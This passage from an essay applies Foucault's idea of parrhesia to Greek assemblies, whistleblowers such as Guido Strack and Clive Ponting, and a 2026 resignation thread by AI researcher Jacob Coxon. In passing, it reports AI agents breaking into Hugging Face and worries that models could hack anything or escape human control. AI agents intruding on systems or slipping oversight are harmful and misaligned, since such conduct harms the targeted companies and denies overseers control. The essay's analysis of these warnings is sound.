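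In the second speech, a eulogy for the first year's dead, Pericles says that the laws treat everyone equally in private disputes but that public standing depends on merit. He calls Athens a democracy because the city is run in the interest of the many. Foucault noted that this definition does not include an equal share of power or an equal right to speak for everyone, so it allows for a leader.

By the third speech, plague has struck Athens and the war is going badly. The Athenians are furious with Pericles and have sent envoys to Sparta to ask for peace. He calls an assembly, says that he expected their anger, and reproaches them for losing heart. Foucault admired him for criticizing the citizens who were breaking the pact instead of blaming someone else, as a flatterer would have done. According to Thucydides, the Athenians fined him anyway, but soon elected him general again.

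The rule that a parrhesiast is always weaker than his hearer can still apply to Pericles if the hearer is the assembly and not each citizen in it. He had more influence than any other Athenian, but the assembly as a whole could ruin him. A famous scientist is in a similar position. Geoffrey Hinton has far more influence than nearly anyone who reads his warnings about AI. His fame helps him to be heard, but it also means that any risk he takes by speaking would have to come from someone or something with more power over him than a typical reader has.

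### The counterfeits

The rectangle explains how democratic speech can go wrong. A flatterer may have great ascendancy but no courage, and a skilled rhetorician may lead the assembly towards something he does not believe. An ignorant man may win by being loud, though nothing he says is true. Critical Legal Thinking treats the risk of exile or death as a check meant to discourage unsuitable speakers, and reports that the Greeks no longer thought it worked after Pericles died. The check is weak because it bears hardest on people who say unpopular things and barely affects those who please the crowd.

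Euripides staged the problem in *Orestes* in 408 BC. The assembly at Argos has to decide what to do with Orestes and Electra, who have killed their mother, and a messenger describes the four speakers to Electra. The herald Talthybius speaks first. He praises the dead Agamemnon but criticises his son Orestes, and keeps glancing at the friends of Aegisthus, who are now in power. Foucault explained that Talthybius has to speak ambiguously because he depends on powerful people. Diomedes, a hero of the Trojan War, says what he thinks and proposes exile. Some of the crowd shout approval and others disagree.

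The other two speakers are unnamed. One has, in the Greek phrase, a mouth without a door. He is arrogant, holds his citizenship by dubious means, and relies on noise and on what the messenger calls ignorant outspokenness (*parrhesia*). He demands death by stoning. The last speaker is a brave and honest small farmer who works his own land and seldom comes to the marketplace. He proposes crowning Orestes for avenging his father, and argues that no soldier would leave for war if men who stayed at home could seduce his wife. Honest people agree with him, but the assembly follows the arrogant speaker and condemns Orestes to death.

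Foucault thought the loud man's parrhesia was bad because the man lacked *mathesis*, learning or wisdom. Frankness and courage no longer seemed enough to reveal the truth, and a speaker also needed some kind of education. The farmer's education was probably the experience he had gained by running his land. The messenger also says that Tyndareos, Clytemnestra's father, had told the loud man what to say, a fault that Foucault's Berkeley list leaves out. This alone would disqualify the speaker under the Berkeley definition, since he was passing off someone else's opinion as his own.

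The scene is less clear-cut than Foucault made it. The messenger is an old dependant of Agamemnon's family talking to Agamemnon's daughter. A friend of Clytemnestra might have called the farmer the ignorant one, for wanting to crown a man who had killed his mother. Foucault also matched the two unnamed speakers with real politicians, the loud one with Cleophon, who led the democrats and wanted to continue the war with Sparta, and the farmer with Theramenes, who wanted to reserve the main political rights for landowners. So "bad parrhesia" was partly one party's name for the other's speakers. Foucault warned that most surviving texts on the subject come from writers who distrusted democracy.

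In one of these texts, an anonymous author whom scholars call the Old Oligarch pretends to praise the Athenians for letting vulgar men speak. He says the people understand that an ignorant man on their side is more useful to them than a wise man who is not. He meant this as satire, but it is a fair argument for isegoria. Experts have interests of their own, and a public that listened only to them would have to trust them not to put those interests first.

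The orator Isocrates made a simpler complaint in *On the Peace* (355 BC). He told the Athenians that they chose intelligent advisers for their private business but listened to the worst speakers in public affairs and drove the rest from the platform. Only reckless orators and comic poets, he said, still had freedom of speech. He called the successful speakers flatterers because they said only what the people wanted to hear. A listener can often judge on the spot whether a speaker is doing this. But popular opinions are sometimes true, and someone who enjoys a quarrel can contradict an audience without caring whether he is right.

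### Schwartz on the United States

Schwartz (2025) makes a version of the Greek complaint about the United States. In *All This Fearless Speaking Is Really Fearful Screaming*, he argues that bad parrhesia pervades both the right and the left. He thinks Americans have come to equate fearlessness with attacking someone, so speakers try to look fearless and audiences expect a "rhetorical gunslinger". He recommends other kinds of fearlessness, including silence, listening, curiosity, and frank speech that aims at agreement.

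Euripides used the word parrhesia before Diogenes, the best-known Cynic, was born, and citizens were using parrhesia to advise one another before there were any Cynics. Schwartz, however, calls it originally a Cynic term and describes the modern fault as a corruption of the Cynics' confrontational style. Given the earlier civic use, conciliatory frankness departs less from the Greek tradition than Schwartz suggests.

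Schwartz's classification is more useful than his history. He distinguishes the recipient, whom the speech criticises, from the audience, for whose benefit the speaker claims to speak. He describes three kinds of bad parrhesiast. The reckless speaker says what he thinks without regard for the power relations between himself and the recipient. The duplicitous speaker knows that he has more power than the recipient or the audience, and intends his speech to hide this or distract from it. The unjust speaker, whom Schwartz adds to the two types he finds in Foucault, is sincere but badly misjudges the person he confronts, usually by assuming that anyone in a high position must be powerful in every situation. Schwartz's main example of bad parrhesia is the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who presents himself as speaking truth to an immoral elite while addressing ordinary Americans.

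A listener would have trouble applying the definition of duplicity during a speech, because it depends on what the speaker knows and intends. Evidence about that tends to come later, if at all, from private messages or former colleagues. The definition may also miss the loud man in *Orestes*, because the power behind his speech is Tyndareos's and nothing suggests that the man himself has much to hide.

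A listener can apply parts of the classification immediately. He can find out roughly how much money, rank and publicity a speaker has, and can see whether the speaker is addressing the people he criticises or only people who already dislike them. The choice of audience is weak evidence on its own, since an honest employee may turn to the public because his company refused to listen. Injustice is harder for an outsider to detect. Suppose an engineer publicly blames the head of a safety team for letting a dangerous model out. Whether this is unjust depends on whether the team head had the authority to stop the release, which few readers would know.

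Schwartz's definitions therefore give a listener some good questions to ask at the time, but the listener will usually have to wait to know for sure whether the speaker was duplicitous. Even knowing that would not settle whether the speech was true. A chief executive might warn that AI is dangerous to draw attention away from his own power over it, and still be correct. A wealthy investor who presents himself as a brave dissenter from AI panic could be equally duplicitous and also correct.

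### Who hears a laboratory employee

In *The Bacchae*, the man who hears the bad news can also punish the messenger. An employee of a frontier laboratory who raises a concern, whether leaving or staying, may have several hearers, and often the one who listens has no power to hurt him.

The researcher's managers are the closest to Pentheus. They can dismiss him or move him to duller work, and they can also promise not to. But a manager's promise may not bind the manager's superiors or successor.

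An employee who goes to the company's board may get a better hearing, because the board can overrule the managers, but he may also make an enemy of the manager he bypassed. The value of the board's protection depends on whether the board would win a conflict with the chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

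Colleagues resemble the friend in Foucault's example. They usually cannot fire the speaker, but they can stop trusting him or start avoiding him. If their savings are in company shares, they may also not want to hear the warning, a little like an assembly that does not want to hear that the war is going badly.

A government official has no power over the employee's job and may welcome the information. The employee is also not criticising the official, unless the warning is that the government itself has failed to act. The danger comes from the employer, if it learns of the conversation. The official can promise to keep the employee's name secret but, without a law against retaliation, cannot promise how the employer will behave.

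The public can ridicule the speaker or ignore him, and nobody can make a promise on its behalf. It can also reward him with attention, which tempts him to flatter it. People who already distrust AI companies will enjoy hearing that one such company is reckless, and a researcher who tells them their fears are exaggerated may lose their goodwill. At a company staff meeting, he might well find it easier to say the fears are exaggerated than to say the company is reckless.

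## Parrhesia compared with prophecy, wisdom and technical teaching

In the opening lecture of his last course, on 1 February 1984, Foucault compared the parrhesiast with three other truth-tellers: the prophet, the sage and the teacher of a skill. He had just contrasted frank speech with rhetoric and did not want his audience to conclude that a parrhesiast was a trained professional like a rhetorician. In *El coraje de la verdad* (Foucault, 2010), the Spanish edition of the course, he calls parrhesia an attitude, closer to a virtue than a trade.

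Foucault studied how the prophet, the sage, the technical teacher and the parrhesiast each present themselves as someone who tells the truth, and how other people come to accept them as such. He set aside the content of what they said. Two people can therefore say the same thing in different modes. A priest may predict the city's fall on the grounds that Apollo has revealed it, and a general may predict it because he has counted the enemy's ships.

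### The four modes

| | In whose name he speaks | What he speaks about | Whether he must speak | What he risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | Another's, usually a god's | Fate, or what is to come | Foucault does not say | Foucault does not say |
| Sage | His own | Being, or the nature of the world and of things | No | Foucault names no risk |
| Technician or teacher | A tradition's | Technique, or skills that people learn by practice | Yes, to pass on what he learned | Nothing |
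| Parrhesiast | His own | Conduct, or how particular people live and act | Yes, as a duty | His relationship with the hearer, and sometimes his life |

A prophet passes on words that are not his own and reveals a future that nobody else can see. He also tends to speak in riddles, which his hearers have to interpret and may misunderstand. The parrhesiast gives his own opinion about the present. He puts it so plainly that the hearer can act on it at once, and the hearer's difficulty is in accepting it rather than understanding it.

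Foucault linked this contrast to two reasons people fail to see things. They cannot see the future because they are human, and honesty would not change that. They also fail to see their own faults because they are inattentive, complacent or cowardly, and a frank speaker can help them see those faults.

The prophets of Greek tragedy do not always speak in the prophetic mode. Harcourt recalls that Foucault often discussed Tiresias, the blind seer in Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*. Tiresias at first refuses to speak. When King Oedipus accuses him of plotting the previous king's murder, he answers that Oedipus is the murderer. Tiresias is a prophet, but here he speaks plainly about the man in front of him, who has the power to punish him.

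The sage is closer to the parrhesiast, because he speaks for himself even if a god or a tradition inspired his wisdom. But *An apology for philosophy on the contested relationship between truth and politics* quotes Foucault's remark that the sage is "wise in and for himself, and does not need to speak". He speaks when someone questions him or when his city faces an emergency, and his words may be as obscure as a prophet's. He gives advice as general principles of conduct, whereas a parrhesiast tells a particular person what is wrong with their present conduct.

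Foucault based his portrait of the sage on an ancient biography of the philosopher Heraclitus. The citizens of Ephesus had exiled Heraclitus's friend Hermodorus, saying that they wanted nobody who was better than the rest. Heraclitus then refused to write laws for the city and played knucklebones with children instead. He told indignant onlookers that this was better than taking part in politics with them, and later withdrew to the mountains. Foucault called Hermodorus the parrhesiast of the story. A researcher who concludes that his company is reckless, resigns and never mentions it again would be acting as Heraclitus did.

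### Why teaching needs no courage

Foucault used "technicians" to mean people such as doctors, musicians, shoemakers, carpenters and fencing masters, who learned a skill by practising it under someone else. They would know nothing if their teachers had kept quiet, so they have a duty to pass the skill on to the next generation. The parrhesiast also has a duty to speak, but the sage does not.

Teachers differ from the parrhesiast in what they risk. Everyone knows "that you do not need courage to teach", Foucault said in the translation Harcourt quotes, and he added, partly making fun of his own position as a professor, that he knew it before anyone. He argued that a teacher hopes to create a bond with his pupils through shared knowledge and perhaps friendship, while a parrhesiast endangers an existing one. The parrhesiast and his hearer may be reconciled if the hearer accepts what he says,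 but only after the parrhesiast has given the hearer a reason to hate him.

Some teachers do need courage. In 1925 a Tennessee court convicted the schoolteacher John Scopes of teaching evolution, which state law forbade. Foucault could have replied that Scopes was in danger because he contradicted the legislature, and that the same biology lesson would have been safe in Paris. Foucault insisted that the four modes are ways of telling the truth and need not correspond to four professions, so a teacher can instruct his class and defy the authorities in the same sentence.

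An engineer at an AI company who measures how well a new model can write malicious software, and reports the result to the managers who asked for it, is doing technical work. He needs courage to hand in the same report if the managers have made clear that they do not want to hear a bad result before the launch.

### How the modes combine

Foucault used Socrates as his example of someone who combined all four modes. The oracle at Delphi had declared that nobody was wiser than Socrates, and he treated his life of questioning people as a mission from the god, so his frankness began with a prophecy. He had the self-control of a sage, and as a soldier he once stood motionless in the cold, apparently without feeling it. He also had something of the sage's reserve, since he asked questions instead of making speeches, though he said that he knew nothing, while a sage keeps quiet about what he knows.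 Like a technician, he cared about teaching, and wanted to know how anyone could teach young men to be good. At the end of Plato's *Laches* he agrees to take on the sons of two friends. He was a parrhesiast because he stopped people in the street, asked whether they were taking proper care of themselves, and refused to give this up even under threat of death.

Foucault thought different societies had combined the modes in different ways. Greek and Roman philosophers increasingly combined wisdom with parrhesia, and claimed to describe the nature of things in order to tell people how they were living. In the Middle Ages, universities combined wisdom with teaching, and travelling Franciscan and Dominican preachers combined prophecy with parrhesia. These preachers announced that death or the Last Judgement was near, and in the same sermon told listeners frankly what their sins were and how they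 had to change.

He was much less sure about the modern period, and told his audience that his remarks on it were hardly even hypotheses. He suggested that revolutionaries now speak as prophets, because they speak in the name of others about a future they treat as settled. He also suggested that some philosophers still describe being, as the sage did, and that technical truth-telling has moved to scientific, research and teaching institutions. He believed that parrhesia no longer exists as a separate mode and survives only in combination with one of the other three. Revolutionaries use it when they criticise their own society, and philosophers use it when they criticise claims that go beyond what human beings can know.

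Scientists take on the role when they criticise prejudices, existing knowledge, dominant institutions or current ways of doing things. Foucault added that science "cannot avoid doing this, in its very development", in the English version Harcourt gives. Taken literally, this would include nearly all research, since a new result usually corrects an older one. A chemist who corrects a boiling point in a standard table has criticised existing knowledge, but probably at no risk to himself. Foucault did not repeat his condition of danger here, and he may have meant only that science as a whole does some of what frank speakers once did. For an individual scientist, it seems right to require the danger as well. That would exclude the chemist but include a researcher who shows that his employer's safety test does not work and publishes this against the employer's wishes.

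In Paris, Foucault suggested that parrhesia survives in combination with other kinds of truth-telling. On this view, AI researchers can more easily count as speaking with parrhesia than on his Berkeley remark that its Greek form can apparently no longer occur. If the Paris view is right, we should expect their warnings to mix frank criticism with technical claims and predictions, and the mixture is no reason to reject them. But listeners have to separate the parts, because they need different kinds of support.

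### Sorting Coxon's posts

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026 in seven posts totalling about two dozen sentences. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC11's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report. Most of the sentences fall into four groups.

Some of Coxon's statements report what his colleagues think. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is not a marketing stunt. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. He also addressed why they carry on. He thought that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in what is at stake, and that people at Anthropic have, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that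 they must therefore build the technology first.

Here Coxon was a witness, and other people could confirm or deny what he reported. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the reply, in which Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This is good evidence that at least one senior person holds roughly the belief Coxon described. But Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036, while Coxon's "by the end of the decade" runs only to about 2030. Hubinger was also speaking from one company, while Coxon had written of "the people building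 AI" in general. The Associated Press wrote more cautiously that "some" of those working on AI believe this.

Coxon also wrote that neither of the two companies is acting responsibly, and that they are racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, its staff chat program. He added that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry ought to be extraordinarily confident that there is no better way.

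These accusations are narrower than they may sound. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to win would lead to. So when he wrote that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, he was criticising its decision to take part in the race.

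Coxon made his technical judgements in the second post, where he wrote that everyone has seen AI progress in hacking, research and acquiring resources, and that progress is not slowing. He had some standing to say so. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* explains that he worked on pretraining, the long and costly first phase in which a model acquires its basic knowledge. Foucault said that a technician demonstrates what he knows, and Coxon demonstrated nothing in the posts, though seven posts on X are a poor place to do it. He also wrote that events such as the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, have made it easier for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace. That is a political judgement, and someone who trains models has no special authority on it.

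Finally, he forecast that AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power. He doubted that the world is on track to prevent a global race, and thought that preventing one may require a temporary ban on making models more capable. His statement that no other human activity is as dangerous is also a forecast because, although he put it in the present tense, it depends on what AI may do later.

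The words from Coxon that made the headlines, that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", come from a sentence about what other people believe. He never said himself that AI will kill everyone, and he gave no probability. Mint begins its report by quoting the words without the first half of the sentence, as if the belief were his own. He very likely shares it, given what else he wrote. But Foucault said at Berkeley that a frank speaker presents his opinion as his own, and by that standard Coxon was franker about the companies than about the danger of AI killing everyone.

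The last post fits none of the four groups. In it, Coxon asked researchers who still work at the laboratories whether they want to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He also asked whether they should keep their heads down because it is happening anyway, or call for different conditions. This part of the thread is the most like Socrates, who also questioned people about how they were living and left them to answer.

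### The objection from prediction

A reader of Foucault's lecture might object that Coxon is a prophet. Foucault said that the parrhesiast reveals what is and does not tell the future, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, does not exist yet. The objection is also that a speaker's courage cannot give his listeners the knowledge they lack, since even a brave person cannot see what AI systems will do in 2030.

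Foucault told an interviewer, Stephen Riggins, that he never behaved like a prophet and that his books did not tell people what to do. *Risking Prophecy in the Modern State*, an essay on his writings about the Iranian Revolution, finds his remarks on the intellectual's prophetic voice ambivalent. He also seems to have changed what he meant by the word. In the interview a prophet is someone who gives instructions, whereas in the 1984 lecture a prophet never gives a clear instruction, and the parrhesiast is the one whose words the hearer can act on directly. Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban would count as prophetic only in the earlier sense.

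Coxon is not a prophet in the lecture's full sense either. He claims no revelation, he speaks for himself in most of the thread, and nobody needs an interpreter to understand him. Someone who has trained AI models and predicts what they will be able to do is more like a doctor giving a prognosis, and Foucault counted doctors among the technicians. But this comparison does not answer the objection, because a technician is not a parrhesiast.

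A forecast can carry an accusation about the present. Medieval preachers did this when they announced the Last Judgement and told their listeners what they were doing wrong. Foucault said that a parrhesiast may tell people the possible consequences of a decision they are making, which is a modest kind of forecast. Some of his examples of the word *parrhesia* came from Demosthenes' speeches against Philip of Macedon, in which the orator warned the Athenians about a growing danger and blamed them for doing too little about it.

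An accusation of recklessness is generally about what someone is doing now, though it assumes that the conduct may well cause harm. A man who speeds through a village is reckless even if he hits nobody, because driving like that may well kill someone. Coxon's charge that the companies are gambling with our lives has the same form. Since reckless gambles sometimes succeed, the charge could be true even if AI turns out to be harmless.

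The accusation of irresponsibility would be weaker if there had never been any real chance of disaster, but what the people in charge believed would still matter. Someone who helps to build AI while thinking there is more than a 10% chance that it will kill everyone owes other people a justification, even if his estimate is far too high. Coxon's report of his colleagues' fears is therefore important to his criticism. He also reported their justification, that less careful people would build the technology if they stopped. Stanciuc sees this as a trap rather than hypocrisy, because nobody involved thinks he can stop alone. Whether the companies are acting irresponsibly depends largely on how good that justification is. A listener can examine it without knowing whether AI will kill anyone, but he has to form a view about what competitors would do.

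On this reply, therefore, Coxon is still practising parrhesia when he says that neither company is acting responsibly, that they are racing and gambling, and that a private company should not start such a gamble. His demand for extraordinary confidence and his questions to laboratory researchers also count, because these concern what people are doing or deciding now. His claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private counts even without the reply, since it was already about present conduct. It may be the most parrhesiastic sentence in the thread, because in it he accuses powerful people in his own industry of a lack of frankness.

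The reply does not work for Coxon's prediction of superhuman systems that can hack anything, his ranking of AI as the most dangerous human activity, or his doubts about preventing a global race. He may be right about all of these, but a listener has to judge them as forecasts, by the evidence. His claim that progress is not slowing is about the present, but it criticises nobody, so it remains a technical judgement.

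The preachers also show how the combination can mislead. A villager who recognised his own sins in a sermon may have found it easier to believe that the Last Judgement was near, although his sins were no evidence about the date. Similarly, a reader whom Coxon convinces that the companies are reckless may become more confident that superhuman systems will arrive soon, without learning anything new about the timing.

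A researcher who tells his worried colleagues that AI will stay under human control is also making a forecast, and it needs evidence just as Coxon's do. If he adds that they are frightening the public with probabilities they cannot support, that part can be parrhesia, because it criticises something they are doing now.

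## Whistleblowing as a modern form of parrhesia

Coxon accused the AI companies of recklessness without claiming that anyone had broken a rule. Scholars who apply Foucault's lectures to the modern workplace mostly start instead with employees who reveal misconduct. Ralph Nader, an American consumer advocate, usually gets the credit for calling such people whistleblowers. According to *The ethico-politics of whistleblowing*, a journal editorial, he introduced the term in 1971 and based the practice on citizens' right to be informed and to take part in important decisions.

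### The argument and its premises

The argument that whistleblowers are present-day parrhesiasts comes from political theory and organisation studies, the field that examines how companies and public agencies work. It has five premises.

1. Parrhesia is frank, voluntary criticism of someone more powerful. The speaker believes it, offers it out of duty and takes a risk by doing so.
2. A whistleblower criticises people who have power over him, usually his managers, and wants to change what they are doing.
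3. He risks his livelihood, if not his life.
4. He believes what he says, could have kept quiet, and speaks because he thinks he ought to.
5. Anyone who does all this is a parrhesiast, even in an office that no Greek would recognise.

Greene, Horvath and Browning, in *Truth Telling Organizational Democracy*, list courage and freedom alongside Foucault's five conditions as elements that whistleblowing shares with parrhesia.

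Much of the support for the third and fourth premises comes from whistleblowers themselves. C. Fred Alford, who spent a year talking with a group of them, concluded that all had acted morally and at risk to themselves. *Whistleblowing, Parrhesia and the Contestation of Truth in the Workplace* (Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch, 2016) cites his finding in support of the argument. But an employee whose company quickly fixes the problem may never think of himself as a whistleblower. Guido Strack, a European Union official whose case the paper describes, did not know the word when he first complained. People began calling him a whistleblower after he had made a formal report and his employer had taken steps against him. If retaliation makes people more likely to be called whistleblowers, studies of whistleblowers will find that nearly all of them took risks.

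*Keeping Democracy Vibrant* (Mansbach, 2009) gives a more political version, describing whistleblowing as an act of radical democratisation in which an employee uses candour to recover an identity he had subordinated to the corporation. Employees have no vote on what their managers decide. An employee who tells the public about a dangerous product acts as a citizen and treats the decision to sell it as one that other citizens may judge. This account is attractive, but the whistleblower, like the managers, is unelected, and he alone decides which of the company's secrets the public should have.

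Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch accept the resemblance but qualify the fifth premise. They think modern organisations have changed frank speech, because laws and company policies now prescribe who may complain, about what, to whom and in what form. They call complaints that follow such rules "institutionalised critique" and contrast them with parrhesia. In their account, Strack practised first institutionalised critique and then parrhesia.

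### Guido Strack and the Publications Office

Strack, a German lawyer, headed a section of the EU's Publications Office in Luxembourg. His team produced consolidated versions of European laws, which incorporate all later amendments into the original text. In June 2000 the office outsourced this work to Advanced Document Logistics (ADL), whose prices were far lower than anyone else's. In *Evidence to the Budgetary Control Committee of the European Parliament*, Strack (2011) recalled that ADL was supposed to reach full production, up to 13,000 pages a week, within three months. A year later it was delivering about 40% of the planned volume, and his team had to send back about 30% of what arrived.

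The contract allowed heavy penalties, including €1,000 for each error. Strack kept asking his superiors to impose them, but they never did. In the summer of 2001 he learned that they were negotiating with ADL without telling him. He also came across an email in which ADL threatened to withdraw unless the office paid more.

That autumn his superiors changed the contract. Until then the office had paid for each step of the work separately, up to a maximum price per page, and the change made the maximum the standard price. Strack calculated that the office had been paying just over half the maximum on average, so the cost nearly doubled. He estimated the loss to taxpayers at €4 million. A central committee in Brussels had to approve the change, and his superiors told it that technical innovations would save 14%. Strack said there were no innovations. The saving existed only relative to the original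 cost estimates, which had been much too high.

Strack confronted his superiors. "What you are doing is unacceptable," he remembered saying, adding that they were violating legal norms. His boss told him, more or less clearly, that this was politics and that he should keep out of it. Strack told Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch that his superiors then stopped informing him about meetings and separated his team from the rest of the department. He left for a lower position elsewhere in the European Commission.

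In April 2002 the Commission adopted a decision requiring officials to report suspected fraud and other illegal activity to their head of service or to OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. Strack emailed the head of OLAF that summer. When he asked a month later why he had heard nothing, he learned that the head of OLAF had deleted the message by accident. Strack sent it again, with 101 pages of emails, meeting minutes and statistics.

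OLAF opened a case in October 2002 and closed it in February 2004 without further action. In its final report, OLAF described the events as "nothing more than commercial decisions in the context of a difficult contract". Strack pointed out that OLAF had accepted all the facts he supplied in that same report. In an internal document in June 2004, OLAF's supervisory committee wrote that the investigation left an unsatisfactory impression, and criticised OLAF for gathering so little evidence.

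OLAF had also revealed Strack's name to the people he accused. The Commission later told the European Parliament that Strack had not wanted his identity kept secret. Strack said he had agreed to disclosure only if the investigation required it.

In 2003 Strack's former boss wrote in an appraisal that Strack had failed to motivate his team, although the previous one had praised the enthusiasm he created. Strack became ill, and his family broke up. The EU retired him as unfit for work in 2005, at age 40. He founded a German whistleblowers' association the next year and later testified on whistleblower protection before committees of the German parliament. In 2008 he won two court cases about his appraisal and promotion because the Commission had made procedural errors. By May 2011 he had brought 20 court cases and made 22 complaints to the European Ombudsman, who had found maladministration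 in eight. *Strack v Commission* (2016), a judgment on his request for documents from OLAF's file, came almost fourteen years after his first email.

Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch interviewed Strack and read many documents, but they did not interview his superiors, and they say they were not trying to establish whose account was true. OLAF's report supports him on the basic facts, including that the office had potentially misled the committee in Brussels. His superiors' motives are less certain. They may have thought losing the contractor would cost more than paying it.

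### The modes of truth-telling in the exchange

Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch find three of Foucault's four modes in the exchange. Strack was using parrhesia when he told his superiors that their conduct was unacceptable, and speaking as a technician when he added that it was illegal, because he was drawing on his legal training. They think his boss's reply, that this was politics, belongs to the mode of the sage, because it states what kind of thing the situation is. They say the same of OLAF's phrase about commercial decisions.

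The boss is not much like Foucault's sage, who is wise and has no need to speak, while the boss wanted a subordinate to stop asking questions. But the comparison highlights that neither the boss nor OLAF denied what Strack said. They redescribed the events so that his criticism no longer seemed to apply. A company could answer a warning about a risky AI model in the same way, by calling the release a business decision.

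Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch do not count the email to OLAF as parrhesia, though it made the same accusation. Strack wrote it as an official with a legal duty to report, he sent it through a channel the Commission had prescribed, and it predictably led to the opening of a case. They compare the email to a performative utterance, such as a chairman's words when he opens a meeting. They add that Strack wanted his complaint on record in case of retaliation, so he was protecting himself more than taking a risk.

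Using an official channel does not seem enough to rule out parrhesia. Pericles was a parrhesiast even though he spoke in the Athenian assembly, which was also an official channel. Strack, too, could predict little beyond the opening of a case. His motives were also more mixed than this reading suggests. In his evidence, he gave three reasons for writing to OLAF: his conscience would not leave him alone, he feared that a reorganisation would send him back to his old office and wanted the matter documented, and the new rules obliged him to report. He called the last reason the actual trigger.

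A better reason to treat the email differently is that Strack sent it to investigators and hoped the people it accused would not find out. In the earlier confrontation he had criticised his superiors to their faces, and he seems to have suffered for that first. He believed that his former boss wrote the bad appraisal before learning that Strack had contacted OLAF.

Jing (2023), in *Speaking Truth to Power*, raises a more general objection, also from Foucault. The usual picture of the whistleblower assumes that truth is independent of power, and if there is no such truth, whistleblowing loses its meaning. Jing proposes to base its meaning on the "practice of freedom" instead. In Strack's case this concedes too much, because adding up the invoices would show whether the office had been paying half the maximum price. The total did not depend on his superiors' power, although that power affected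 whether anyone would do the sum.

### Loyalty and candour in the civil service

Officials who give frank advice as part of their job are harder to classify than Strack. Barratt (2020), in *Parrhesia and the ethics of public service*, argues that the British civil service adopted the ancient ideal of the ruler's frank adviser in the mid-nineteenth century. Reformers wanted officials who were recruited on merit and had enough independence of character to tell ministers the truth. Warren Fisher, the first head of the modern civil service, said that an official who saw a minister doing something shady should tell him "this is a damn swindle sir and you can't do it".

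Such an official owes the minister both loyalty and candour. Traditionally, he reconciled the two by speaking frankly in private and then carrying out the minister's decision. When ministers welcomed frank advice, giving it was close to ordinary technical work. Foucault's condition that the speaker be in danger is easier to meet if a minister can punish the adviser, for example by blocking his promotion.

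Margaret Thatcher's government made this more likely after 1979. Many Conservatives believed that officials had used frank advice to obstruct the previous Conservative government. Thatcher believed that only politicians should decide policy, and her ministers took a new interest in who reached the highest posts and favoured officials with a "can do" attitude. They had a democratic argument, since voters can remove a minister but not his advisers. The head of the civil service, who challenged Thatcher several times, later said the "grovel count" had been high in those years.

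Clive Ponting, a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, found that he could no longer be both loyal and candid. He tried to raise concerns about the government's account to Parliament of the sinking of an Argentine ship in the Falklands War, but his superiors ignored him. He then gave documents to a Labour member of Parliament. According to Barratt, the documents showed that the sinking had breached the rules of engagement, contrary to what Parliament had heard. The government prosecuted Ponting under the Official Secrets Act, and he said he had acted in the public interest. The judge told the jury that the public interest was whatever the government of the day said it was, but the jury acquitted him.

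After the trial the head of the civil service said that an official with a troubled conscience should consult his superiors and, if that failed, resign. The senior officials' staff association thought this too narrow and asked for a written code of conduct and a right of appeal to an independent body. By 2010 both main parties had accepted a code with legal force. Barratt thinks the code does little without consistent support from politicians, who have often praised candour while bringing in more political appointees and making officials' careers depend on their enthusiasm for government policy.

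### Where the two concepts part

Whistleblowers usually provide evidence. Strack sent OLAF 101 pages of it, and an investigator can check an invoice without knowing whether the sender is brave. A parrhesiast's authority, however, depends on his character. Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch use this to explain why organisations so often call their critics unreliable or morally dubious, a defence that does little against a genuine document. They also think a parrhesiast disrupts an organisation by saying aloud what people there already know. Strack's superiors already knew the facts when he confronted them, but the Brussels committee would have learned something new, because it had approved the new contract on the basis of the 14% saving.

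Some whistleblowers hope for a reward. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, recommends that governments consider offering rewards, and Strack praised the American False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money they recover. A person who reports fraud only for the money is not a parrhesiast, because he does not act from duty. Someone who would have reported it anyway can accept the reward and still be a parrhesiast, but others may find it hard to tell the two apart.

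The website WikiLeaks lets whistleblowers leak documents anonymously, and *The ethico-politics of whistleblowing* calls it an instance of "networked parrhesia". This stretches the concept too far if it includes the anonymous source. He may be brave, since he could go to prison if identified, but a parrhesiast commits himself to being the person who said it, and an anonymous source avoids doing that.

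Finally, whistleblowers generally allege that someone has broken a rule. Strack could cite a contract and procurement law. Plato had no law to cite against Dionysius, because it was not illegal in Syracuse for a tyrant to be cowardly or unjust.

### Hidden wrongdoing and lawful danger

Suppose an AI company tells a regulator that it tested a model before release, but one of its engineers knows that it skipped the test. He reports this and hands over the internal records. A peer at another company knows of no broken promises by his employer, but he thinks its next model, which it is legally allowed to train, could escape human control, and he says so publicly.

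An investigator can check the first man's claim that the company lied by comparing the records with what it told the regulator. This does not require an opinion on how dangerous AI is. The second man and his critics may agree about everything the company has done but still disagree because they expect different things from future models or would accept different levels of risk. If he is right, the remedy is a new law or a change of plan, because there is no existing rule to enforce.

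Inside access also helps the first man more, because only an insider is likely to have the test records. The second man may know useful things about unreleased models, but an outside researcher could make much of his argument from published results.

Coxon's resignation posts are the same kind of warning as the second man's. If he is called a whistleblower, readers may think he has exposed an offence, and if they then learn that he hasn't, they may wrongly conclude that his warning is empty.

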